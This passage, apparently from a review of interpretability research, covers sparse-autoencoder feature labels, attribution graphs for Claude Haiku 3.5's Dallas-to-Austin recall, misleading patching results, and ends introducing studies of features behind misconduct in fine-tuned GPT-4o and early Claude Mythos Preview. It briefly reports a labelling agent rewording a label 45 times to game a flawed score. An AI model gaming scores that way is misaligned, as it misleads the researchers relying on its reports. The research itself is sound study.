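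Absolute scores on the input test are hard to compare across kinds of unit. An SAE feature is usually at exactly zero, so its label fails if none of the ten sentences activates it. A neuron nearly always has a nonzero value, so even a meaningless label should pass about half the time. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap between the 30% in the table and the 86% that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report for neuron labels in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

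### Why one feature may need two descriptions

One sparse autoencoder feature is active on text about bidding and competition, such as "a full out bidding war". VocabProj shows that it promotes "war" in several languages and spellings. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "culture war".

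Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input label with the VocabProj label for 100 Gemma 2 features where both labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation, and such pairs may be more common among features in general, because the sample leaves out every feature for which either label failed a test.

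Researchers can also use output labels to find activating inputs that the usual method misses. The same team took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that appeared "dead" because they had never been active in Neuronpedia's data, and built prompts from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had found for them. These prompts, mostly single words, activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features.

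Reading a feature's tokens from the weights works for only some features, and the share varies by layer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose promoted tokens form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers meet this test, but more than half in the last layer do. Early features can instead have a coherent group of tokens on the input side, which Liu and Deng find by comparing the encoder's weights with the model's token vectors. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features have a coherent group on the output side, though this share depends on the cutoffs Liu and Deng chose.

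They then checked the predictions by ablating 100 such features per layer, each on the prompt where it is strongest, and measuring the change in the logit of the feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers. Removing another feature of matched size at the same position changed that logit by 0.02 to 0.13. So for these features, the weights predict what each feature contributes at the strength it naturally reaches.

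### Agents that test their own labels

A label from the ordinary pipeline is a single guess that nobody revises. In SAGE, by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 proposes several labels for a feature, writes sentences to test each one, checks the feature's values on those sentences, and then accepts, rejects or changes the label. This process narrowed the label "n't" to "can't".

The SAGE paper compares its labels with Neuronpedia-style labels on 120 features from three models, using GPT-5 for both. In one test, a model wrote sentences from the label alone, and the paper measured how often they activated the feature to at least half its known maximum. Averaged over the twelve layers tested, this rate was 0.30 for the baseline labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on existing text rose much less, from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain on the first test is unsurprising,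 since SAGE uses nearly the same procedure to accept labels, writing sentences and checking that they activate the feature. That test also favours narrow labels, because a label that names one reliable trigger and omits three others would get a perfect score.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent in a research project that began in autumn 2025, but its labels scored no better than the ordinary pipeline's. They had first checked 50 labels from EleutherAI's pipeline for a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder against their own standards and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the output, two were factually wrong and three were unclear. Their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could test hypotheses and steer the model being studied. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding, compared with 83.8%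 for the ordinary pipeline.

Human experts with the same kinds of tools averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, the pipeline's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. The experts' labels covered weaker activity and effects on the output, and the scorer apparently had difficulty applying the added conditions. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that many features have no short, accurate description, which would limit every method. Their results also suggest that the scores are flawed. A correct account of a feature's effect did not improve detection or fuzzing scores, so the agent rarely used its steering tool. In one run, it reworded a label over 45 attempts to gain two percentage points.

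*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a detection score depends on the feature, the label and the scorer, so a low score could come from a problem with any of them. The paper proposes measuring how interpretable features are without using labels. For labeling, an agent seems most worthwhile on a few important features, because Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the rate that Paulo and colleagues report for generating labels ($200 per million features).

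### Labels read from the feature's direction

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation, and train the model's later layers to output the feature's label. Once trained, the model can label a new feature from its direction alone, without a search for text that activates it. Despite the system's name, its output is a label in the sense used here, because it is the same for every input.

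The training targets were up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter. The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% of 1,000 new features of similar quality. Without the training, the same model agreed for under 2%. Agreement was much lower in smaller models and at later layers (27% at layer 53).

Meng and colleagues say that a label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. Neuronpedia's labels come from top activating text and have the weaknesses of that method, so a verbalizer that learned to copy those weaknesses would score well. When the two labels differ, either may be right. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and SAEVerbalizer's is "lively atmosphere", but the most active token is always the word "lively", so neither label gives the simplest description.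 Testing the new labels on activations or by steering would settle such cases, but Meng and colleagues did not do this systematically.

### When many features share a label

A label can be accurate and still fail to distinguish its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted repeated labels among 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times. On average, someone who has read a label is about as uncertain which feature it refers to as if they were picking at random from seven.

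Detection scoring cannot detect this, because it tests one feature at a time. McCann proposes a discrimination score that pairs a feature $f$ with a similar one, $g$. A judge sees $f$'s label and two texts, one that activates $f$ but not $g$ and one that activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge should rate the label as a better fit for the first text. Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in other scientific writing. With the label "plural nouns", the judge picks the right text about half the time, whatever the label's detection score. With "plural nouns in algebra", the judge should nearly always be right.

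The 82% probably overstates the problem for features in general. Most of the common labels in this collection concern singular and plural forms, so the features were alike to begin with. Many of the repeated labels also belong to features in different layers, which may deserve the same label and can be told apart by layer. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often but did not measure this. Paulo and colleagues offer some independent support, citing earlier work in which a significant fraction of feature labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. A claim such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which feature.

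### What a good score supports

A label such as "Texas" might stand for any of four claims, and an input score bears most directly on the claim about activity. The score is good evidence for that claim if the label holds up on close negatives and the test covers weak as well as strong activity. It then also supports the claim about information, because a feature's strength is computed from the activation, so the activation must contain whatever the strength reliably tracks. Close negatives matter for this claim too. The "can't" feature is inactive on "won't", so despite its broad label, nobody could use it to find out whether a text contains a negative contraction. A poor score is not evidence that the information is missing, because other features may carry it.

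A feature with an accurate input label may still have no effect on the output, so a claim about its effect needs evidence from the model's outputs. Passing the output test supports such a claim only for interventions of the size tested, on open-ended prompts such as "I think that". A VocabProj label is a prediction of the feature's effect based on the model's weights, and testing it requires an intervention. Liu and Deng's ablations are better evidence about ordinary operation because they remove only what the feature was contributing, though Liu and Deng ran them on the prompts where it contributes most.

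These scores don't test whether the model uses a feature to produce a particular answer. Even if the feature that promotes "war" had perfect input and output scores, we would still need to run the checks from the Houston example to show that the model relies on it to complete "a bidding" with "war" on that prompt.

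## A two-step recall in Claude Haiku 3.5, tested by swapping features

Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the Texas step inside the model and tested it by replacing features for Texas with features for California. They concluded that the model uses both routes at once.

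### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder splits up the activation at one place in a model, which leaves open how the features at one layer produce those at the next. A transcoder is a similar network with a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, define it as

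$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ holds the strengths of the features that read from $x_\ell$, and $\hat y_\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions at every layer plus a sparsity term. That term levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it shrinks strong features less than the toy autoencoder's penalty does.

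Models often repeat and amplify the same information from layer to layer, so letting features write to many layers shortens the chains that a researcher has to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1.

The transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with such a transcoder gives only a rough copy of the model. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt they study, adding back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP's output and reusing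 the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original model's run. The corrected copy's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work the same way.

### The graph for the Dallas prompt

With the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

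$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that each unit of this strength adds to the target's input. To take invented numbers, suppose a Dallas feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, a "state" feature has strength 1 and a weight of 0.6, and the uninterpreted corrections add 0.4. The Texas feature's input is $2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3$, and two-thirds of it comes from Dallas.

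An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the most likely output tokens, and "error nodes" for the corrections. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers score each node by its influence on the output along all paths and remove the weakest. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about a fifth.

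People then label each remaining feature using the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes, and group features that seem to play the same role on this prompt. The "Texas" group contains features for different Texas-related subjects, including one for the state's law and government. The "say a capital" group is more mixed. One of its features promotes the names of US state capitals. Another promotes national capitals more strongly but is most active on lists of US states with their capitals. A third promotes tokens that look unrelated, but is often active just before the name of a national capital. Lindsey and colleagues put a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas in the "say Austin" group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most. These groupings are judgements about a single prompt, and on a question about Texan courts, the law feature might belong in a different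 group from the other Texas features.

In the finished graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some contribution from features for "state". Separately, the features for the word "capital" activate the "say a capital" group. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the score for "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" group. The graph also shows the memorised shortcut, a direct connection from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" group.

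### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers ran tests on Claude Haiku 3.5 itself. They first inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

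To find features for another state, the researchers traced a second prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", and found California features in the position that the Texas features had occupied. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features inhibited and the California features activated, the model completed it with "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in features for other places, some of which were not US states. Changing the answer took a larger injection for these than for states. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism that the Dallas prompt activates, which is plausible because the prompt asks about a state.

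### Why the swap is better evidence than the graph

If the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, Texas features could still have been active as a by-product, but replacing them would have left the answer at "Austin" or perhaps produced something incoherent. The two-step account predicted that the model would answer "Sacramento", which appears nowhere in the prompt, and it did. This also partly addresses the worry about controls, because a random change of the same size might well stop the model from answering "Austin" but would be very unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento".

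Šekrst and Geld consider this experiment the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the test does not rely on the explanation. The features come from the transcoder, but the researchers measured the effect in the production model's answer. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, it would have tended to predict effects that the production model did not show. Šekrst and Geld add that the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so the test reduces dependence on the transcoder but does not remove it.

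Some of the reported effects are also less independent of the graph than others. Because each feature writes to several layers, the researchers compute the changed MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them at those values, and let the model run freely only after the last layer in the range. Nothing inside the range can react to the change, and attention is frozen too, so a feature's direct effect on another feature in that range has to match the graph. When inhibiting the Dallas features weakens the Texas features, the result may therefore do little more than repeat a calculation already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the indirect effects, on later features and on the output, as the real test. The output "Sacramento" is an indirect effect, so it is stronger evidence.

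The swap shows that features for a state can determine which capital the model names. But the researchers pushed the features well beyond their normal strengths, so the result doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer "Austin" comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

### What the method misses

To change the answer meaningfully, the researchers often had to set inhibited features to negative values and inserted features well above their typical strength. In another example, where the model completes an acronym, the output barely changed when they reversed the sign of one group's single feature, but it did change when they set the feature to −5 times its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their feature groups capture only part of each mechanism, so a larger intervention is needed to compensate for the rest. This is reasonable, but an oversized intervention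 can also work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. They also tried a range of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, which makes the results look stronger than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

Some evidence comes from interventions at more ordinary strengths. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, although some of this agreement is automatic for the reason given above. They also disturbed the corrected copy and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The differences grew substantially over further layers, so a chain of several steps is less certain than any single connection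 in it.

The transcoder's reconstruction error for Claude Haiku 3.5 is 21.7%, and all of it goes into error nodes, which nobody can interpret but which make the gap visible. On the Dallas prompt, the researchers could still see enough of the mechanism to design a test that succeeded. But when a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

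A transcoder can also predict the MLP outputs well and still get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The cross-layer transcoder could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged this. For the Dallas prompt, this bias makes a Texas step harder to find, so it is unlikely to have created the one that was found. The shortcut from Dallas directly to "say Austin" may be partly an artefact, because a Dallas feature that can write directly to all later layers could represent in one step what the original model does in two.

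Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model picked that option. They call their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind. They say they chose case studies in which attention is not the interesting part, which is fair for the Dallas prompt but narrows what the method can be used for.

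Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the Dallas result, like their work on how the model plans rhymes, as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular case. They make no claim about how common the mechanism is. When a graph fails, researchers learn very little about whether the model took intermediate steps.

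Even when a graph is successful, a practised reader needs one to two hours to understand it, and testing it can take longer. That is quick for research, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it is far too slow for a model that people use billions of times a day. Grouping features is the hardest part to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering methods and found none that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which grew partly out of working through the Dallas graph by hand, instead groups features by how they behave on prompts written to test particular concepts.

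### The same question in open models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, because its weights are private, but they can apply the method to open models. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have rebuilt the method. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library called Circuit Tracer, which covers small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and EleutherAI released another called Attribute. Neuronpedia's site now lets anyone build a graph, group its features and steer them. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* demonstrates this by steering against two of the steps in the Dallas question.

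In the most informative follow-up, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers the same kind of question, using its ordinary MLP neurons instead of a transcoder. This avoids reconstruction error and leaves no doubt that the units exist. They estimated each neuron's influence using a simplified version of the model, again with attention held fixed, and then tested the neurons in the real model.

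For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons. From these, the researchers selected 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups that match the ones in Claude Haiku 3.5. They steered each group by multiplying its values by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group, which has only two neurons, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer for every group except "state".

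The earlier result partly shaped the groups, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and knew which groups to expect. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one is labeled mainly for Houston and the other for various places in Texas. Arora and colleagues suppressed and amplified neurons but did not insert another state's neurons, so they have no counterpart to the "Sacramento" result.

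Arora and colleagues scaled a single neuron to only between 0 and 2 times its natural value on 50 questions about different cities. The neuron's label is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On most of the questions, the scaling changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently identified the state already, and the neuron helped it get from the state to the capital. This effect is much larger than any Huang and colleagues found for a single neuron in GPT-2 XL. How the neuron was chosen may partly explain the difference. Arora and colleagues used labels to form the "say a capital" group, but only from neurons with a high estimated influence on the answer, and then took the most influential neuron in that group.

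## Interventions that succeed or fail for misleading reasons

Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron and the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that the neuron can affect the answer, but not how the unedited model arrives at "Austin", because an edit can produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the unedited model never uses. Removing a feature can also have no effect, even if the feature matches a concept almost perfectly.

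### A patch that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check by hand. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and combines them into an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and only coordinate 3 carries the input to the output. Coordinate 1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. Coordinate 2 would affect the output strongly, but it is zero on every input.

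Let the base input be −1 and the source input 1, so the hidden values are $(-1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$. Now patch from the source into the base along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a direction that leaves out coordinate 3. This moves the base activation along $v$ until its projection onto $v$ matches the source's:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v = (-1, 0, -1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, -1)$$

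The new output is $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, the same as the source's, yet coordinate 3 is still −1. The patch read the difference between the inputs from coordinate 1 and wrote part of it into coordinate 2, which affects the output. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the output, because the output ignores coordinate 1 and coordinate 2 is zero in both runs.

On ordinary runs the network computes its answer from coordinate 3 alone, but three tests seem to support labelling $v$ "the input value". The projection onto $v$ tracks the input perfectly, and the patch gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Ablating $v$ from the source activation leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, and the output falls to 0, as if the input had been erased.

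Lamsiyah and colleagues work through the same counterexample with different numbers. They point out that an encoder could read such a direction, and so track a real difference between inputs, without identifying the route that produces the output. They don't suggest that every trained SAE has this fault.

### The dispute over GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11, which use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

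The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched for one direction in the layer-8 MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the two names each patch removed, on sentences not used in the search. A value above 100% means the model gives the wrong name the higher logit on average.

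| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, the part of a direction that has no later effect is whatever the layer's output matrix maps to zero. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream with 768 entries, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. For the residual stream, the researchers removed the part that doesn't affect where three of the name-copying heads attend. Removing these parts eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. DAS could even find a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there is weak evidence about what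 the MLP learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they see these directions as facts about the network's geometry. They also argue that good directions would fail a test that removes the ignored part. In the toy network, moving along $(0, -1, 2)$ leaves the output unchanged, so even coordinate 3 has an ignored part. Once that part is removed, patching with the remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, transfers only 20% of the difference between two inputs.

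That 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, it transfers the whole difference. But so does the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction $v$, because both remainders point the same way. At their reduced lengths, the misleading direction's remainder transfers more (40%). So the check cannot identify the working route in the toy network, which supports Wu and colleagues' general point. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the two directions behaved very differently.

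Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the MLP patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components supply the signal, so closing nearly half the gap is a lot for one component. A further experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL is easier to criticise because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which risks overfitting.

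Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could instead contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, in which case the patch exposes something real. They think this unlikely because the same argument would imply such a pair in almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a model, and the result with random weights favours their view. The two groups agree that the signal is in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, patching changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time there and 4% in the MLP.

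### Close matches that never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model that represents 22 concepts in eight dimensions and then trained SAEs on its activations. Bal knew each concept's true direction and counted the concept as recovered if some dictionary direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with that direction. A well-trained SAE recovered all 22. Bal then tested each concept on 500 inputs that contained only that concept. For two concepts, the matching feature never activated on these inputs, although the similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. A deliberately degraded SAE recovered 18 concepts, but the matching features for three of them never activated.

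The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model gave some pairs of concepts opposite directions to save space. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and its ReLU lets a feature be active only on the positive side. When the concept on the negative side is present, the feature's strength is zero, so ablation removes nothing. Steering still works because subtracting the direction produces that concept, so the feature can be used to induce the concept but not to detect it. Keeping the sign in the similarity test would have caught both cases.

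Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Seven had a close match, and one of the matching features never activated. This shows the problem can occur in a real model, but seven matches are far too few to estimate how often it does.

### Real effects that are small

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to just one word, such as a particular noun and its variants. Ablating such a feature should lower the logit of its word. They tested this one layer at a time in seven combinations of model and SAE, using ablations of other features of similar strength as controls. In 178 of 208 layer tests, the word's logit fell significantly more than in the controls.

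Ablating most features lowered the logit very little. For content nouns, which made up about half the features, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of features changed it by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a larger effect, averaging 0.522. Ablations in late layers had much larger direct effects, while ablations in early layers did more to disrupt the layers that followed.

Cho and colleagues read a ranking of likely words directly from the activation before and after each ablation. With LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, the word stayed within twice its old rank for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% for Google's Gemma 2 SAEs. They call this "recovery" and suggest that other LlamaScope features compensate. But they took both readings at the same layer, so later layers could not have compensated for the ablation. The rest of the activation must already have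 pointed to the word. The two sets of SAEs also came from different models, which may explain part of the gap.

### Choosing features by the wrong score

An intervention can fail because researchers chose a poor feature from the thousands usually available. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined scores that rank features by how closely their activity follows a behaviour. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised this to 0.403, while ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed it, even though that edit was four times as large. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, so their wider results matter more.

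They compared two ways of predicting what an edit does. One fits a linear probe to activity on ordinary prompts. The other uses the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry of the activation changes. For a small edit $\Delta(h)$, with $F$ the output score, the expected effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

Across four combinations of model and SAE, when ablating a feature changed the score, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe uses only the final token and predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, which may be why it does worse than random guessing.

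In the toy network, coordinate 2 never varies on ordinary inputs, so observing the network on those inputs can't reveal that the output multiplies this coordinate by 2, however much data is collected. The gradient, $(0, 2, 1)$, does reveal it, and correctly predicts that adding $(1, 1, 0)$ will raise the output by 2. The gradient is therefore a good way to find features that will move the output, but it doesn't show that the route is normally unused.

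Ranking features by the damage from ablating them can mislead for a different reason. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values put 70–99.9% of the variance in activations along a single direction in the middle layers of the models they studied. Many SAEs rebuild this direction from several features whose components in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature spoils the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature looks important. In the five worst-affected models, on average, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most "important" features had no match when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

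To test whether this affects interventions, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". They chose five of the 50 top-ranked features and replaced those features' activations with activations from a sentence with a different subject. The intervention succeeded if this patch changed the verb and a patch from a sentence that differed only in another noun did not. They repeated the test after removing features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, and again with SAEs trained on activations without that direction.

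| Model | Standard ranking | Aligned features dropped | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, never had this problem. In Pythia, someone who saw only the 0% result might have wrongly concluded that the SAE had no usable features for grammatical number. The corrected rates for GPT-2 and Qwen are still poor, and the experiment doesn't show whether better features exist or the information is too spread out for five features to carry it.

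### The wider dispute over sparse autoencoders

Findings like these have fed a broader argument about whether SAEs are worth using. Part of the criticism is about what their interpretability scores measure. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, the features' overall scores were similar to those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find features for particular words. A good average score is therefore not evidence that the model learned to compute anything.

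Other critics compare SAEs with simpler tools. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford researchers, tested methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 and for steering the model towards them. Prompting steered the model best, directions computed from labelled examples were among the best detectors, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent, especially on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

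A later benchmark, CLaS-Bench, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A direction computed as the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, partly because SAEs were available for only some layers, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the SAE.

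Arad, Mueller and Belinkov defend SAEs by arguing that they steer well if researchers choose features by their effect on the output. This fits the evidence that a feature's activity poorly predicts its effect. Peng and colleagues offer a narrower defence, recommending SAEs for discovering unknown concepts but advising against using them to act on known ones. Most benchmarks on which SAEs do badly specify the concept in advance and supply labelled examples, which favours probes. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for has no labels for training a probe. This is a fair reason to use SAEs to generate hypotheses, but the hypotheses still need testing before anyone trusts them.

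### Checks that separate these cases

Researchers can first check the unedited runs to see whether an edit used the model's natural pathway. In the toy network, coordinate 2 is 0 on every ordinary input and reaches 1 only after the patch, which shows that the patch used a route that ordinary inputs don't. In a larger model, researchers can split the edited direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then check whether the first part differs between ordinary inputs. They can also patch the whole layer. If patching the whole layer has no effect but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction may depend on an unused route or on a cancellation. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the earlier layers have added at that token must pass through it.

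The right control depends on the rival explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest a null edit, which runs the editing procedure without changing any feature, to expose damage from the procedure. Random directions of the same length would not have revealed the problem with the toy patch, because few of them would produce exactly the right output. The "is" and "are" experiment needed a more specific control, the same sentence with a different non-subject noun, to show that the patch carried the subject's grammatical number.

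Researchers should also vary the strength of the edit, including strengths the feature reaches naturally, and measure how the output changes (the dose response). The Dallas swap used a strength well beyond that range. But a smooth response does not prove that the edit works through a route the model normally uses. For example, applying half the toy patch moves the output exactly halfway, from −1 to 0.

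An intervention's side effects help show whether a feature is specific to its label. Delisle and Tan found that removing one feature from a GPT-2 SAE could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 17%. Such a feature would seem essential to almost any concept tested.

If an ablation has no effect, the easiest check is whether the feature was active. That check would have explained both of Bal's near-perfect matches. If the feature was active, other features may carry the same information, so the next step is to ablate the likely substitutes along with it.

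## Features linked to misconduct in GPT-4o and Claude Mythos Preview

The edits that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" or "is" to "are" had a right result that researchers knew in advance. AI companies also use features to investigate why a model misbehaves, and in that work nobody can say in advance what the cause looks like inside the model. Two such investigations used sparse autoencoders to find possible explanations and steering to test them. OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o it had deliberately trained on bad advice, and found a feature that pushes behaviour in the direction its name suggests. Anthropic studied reckless actions by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and found that strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model less likely to take the unsafe action.

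### Comparing GPT-4o before and after bad fine-tuning

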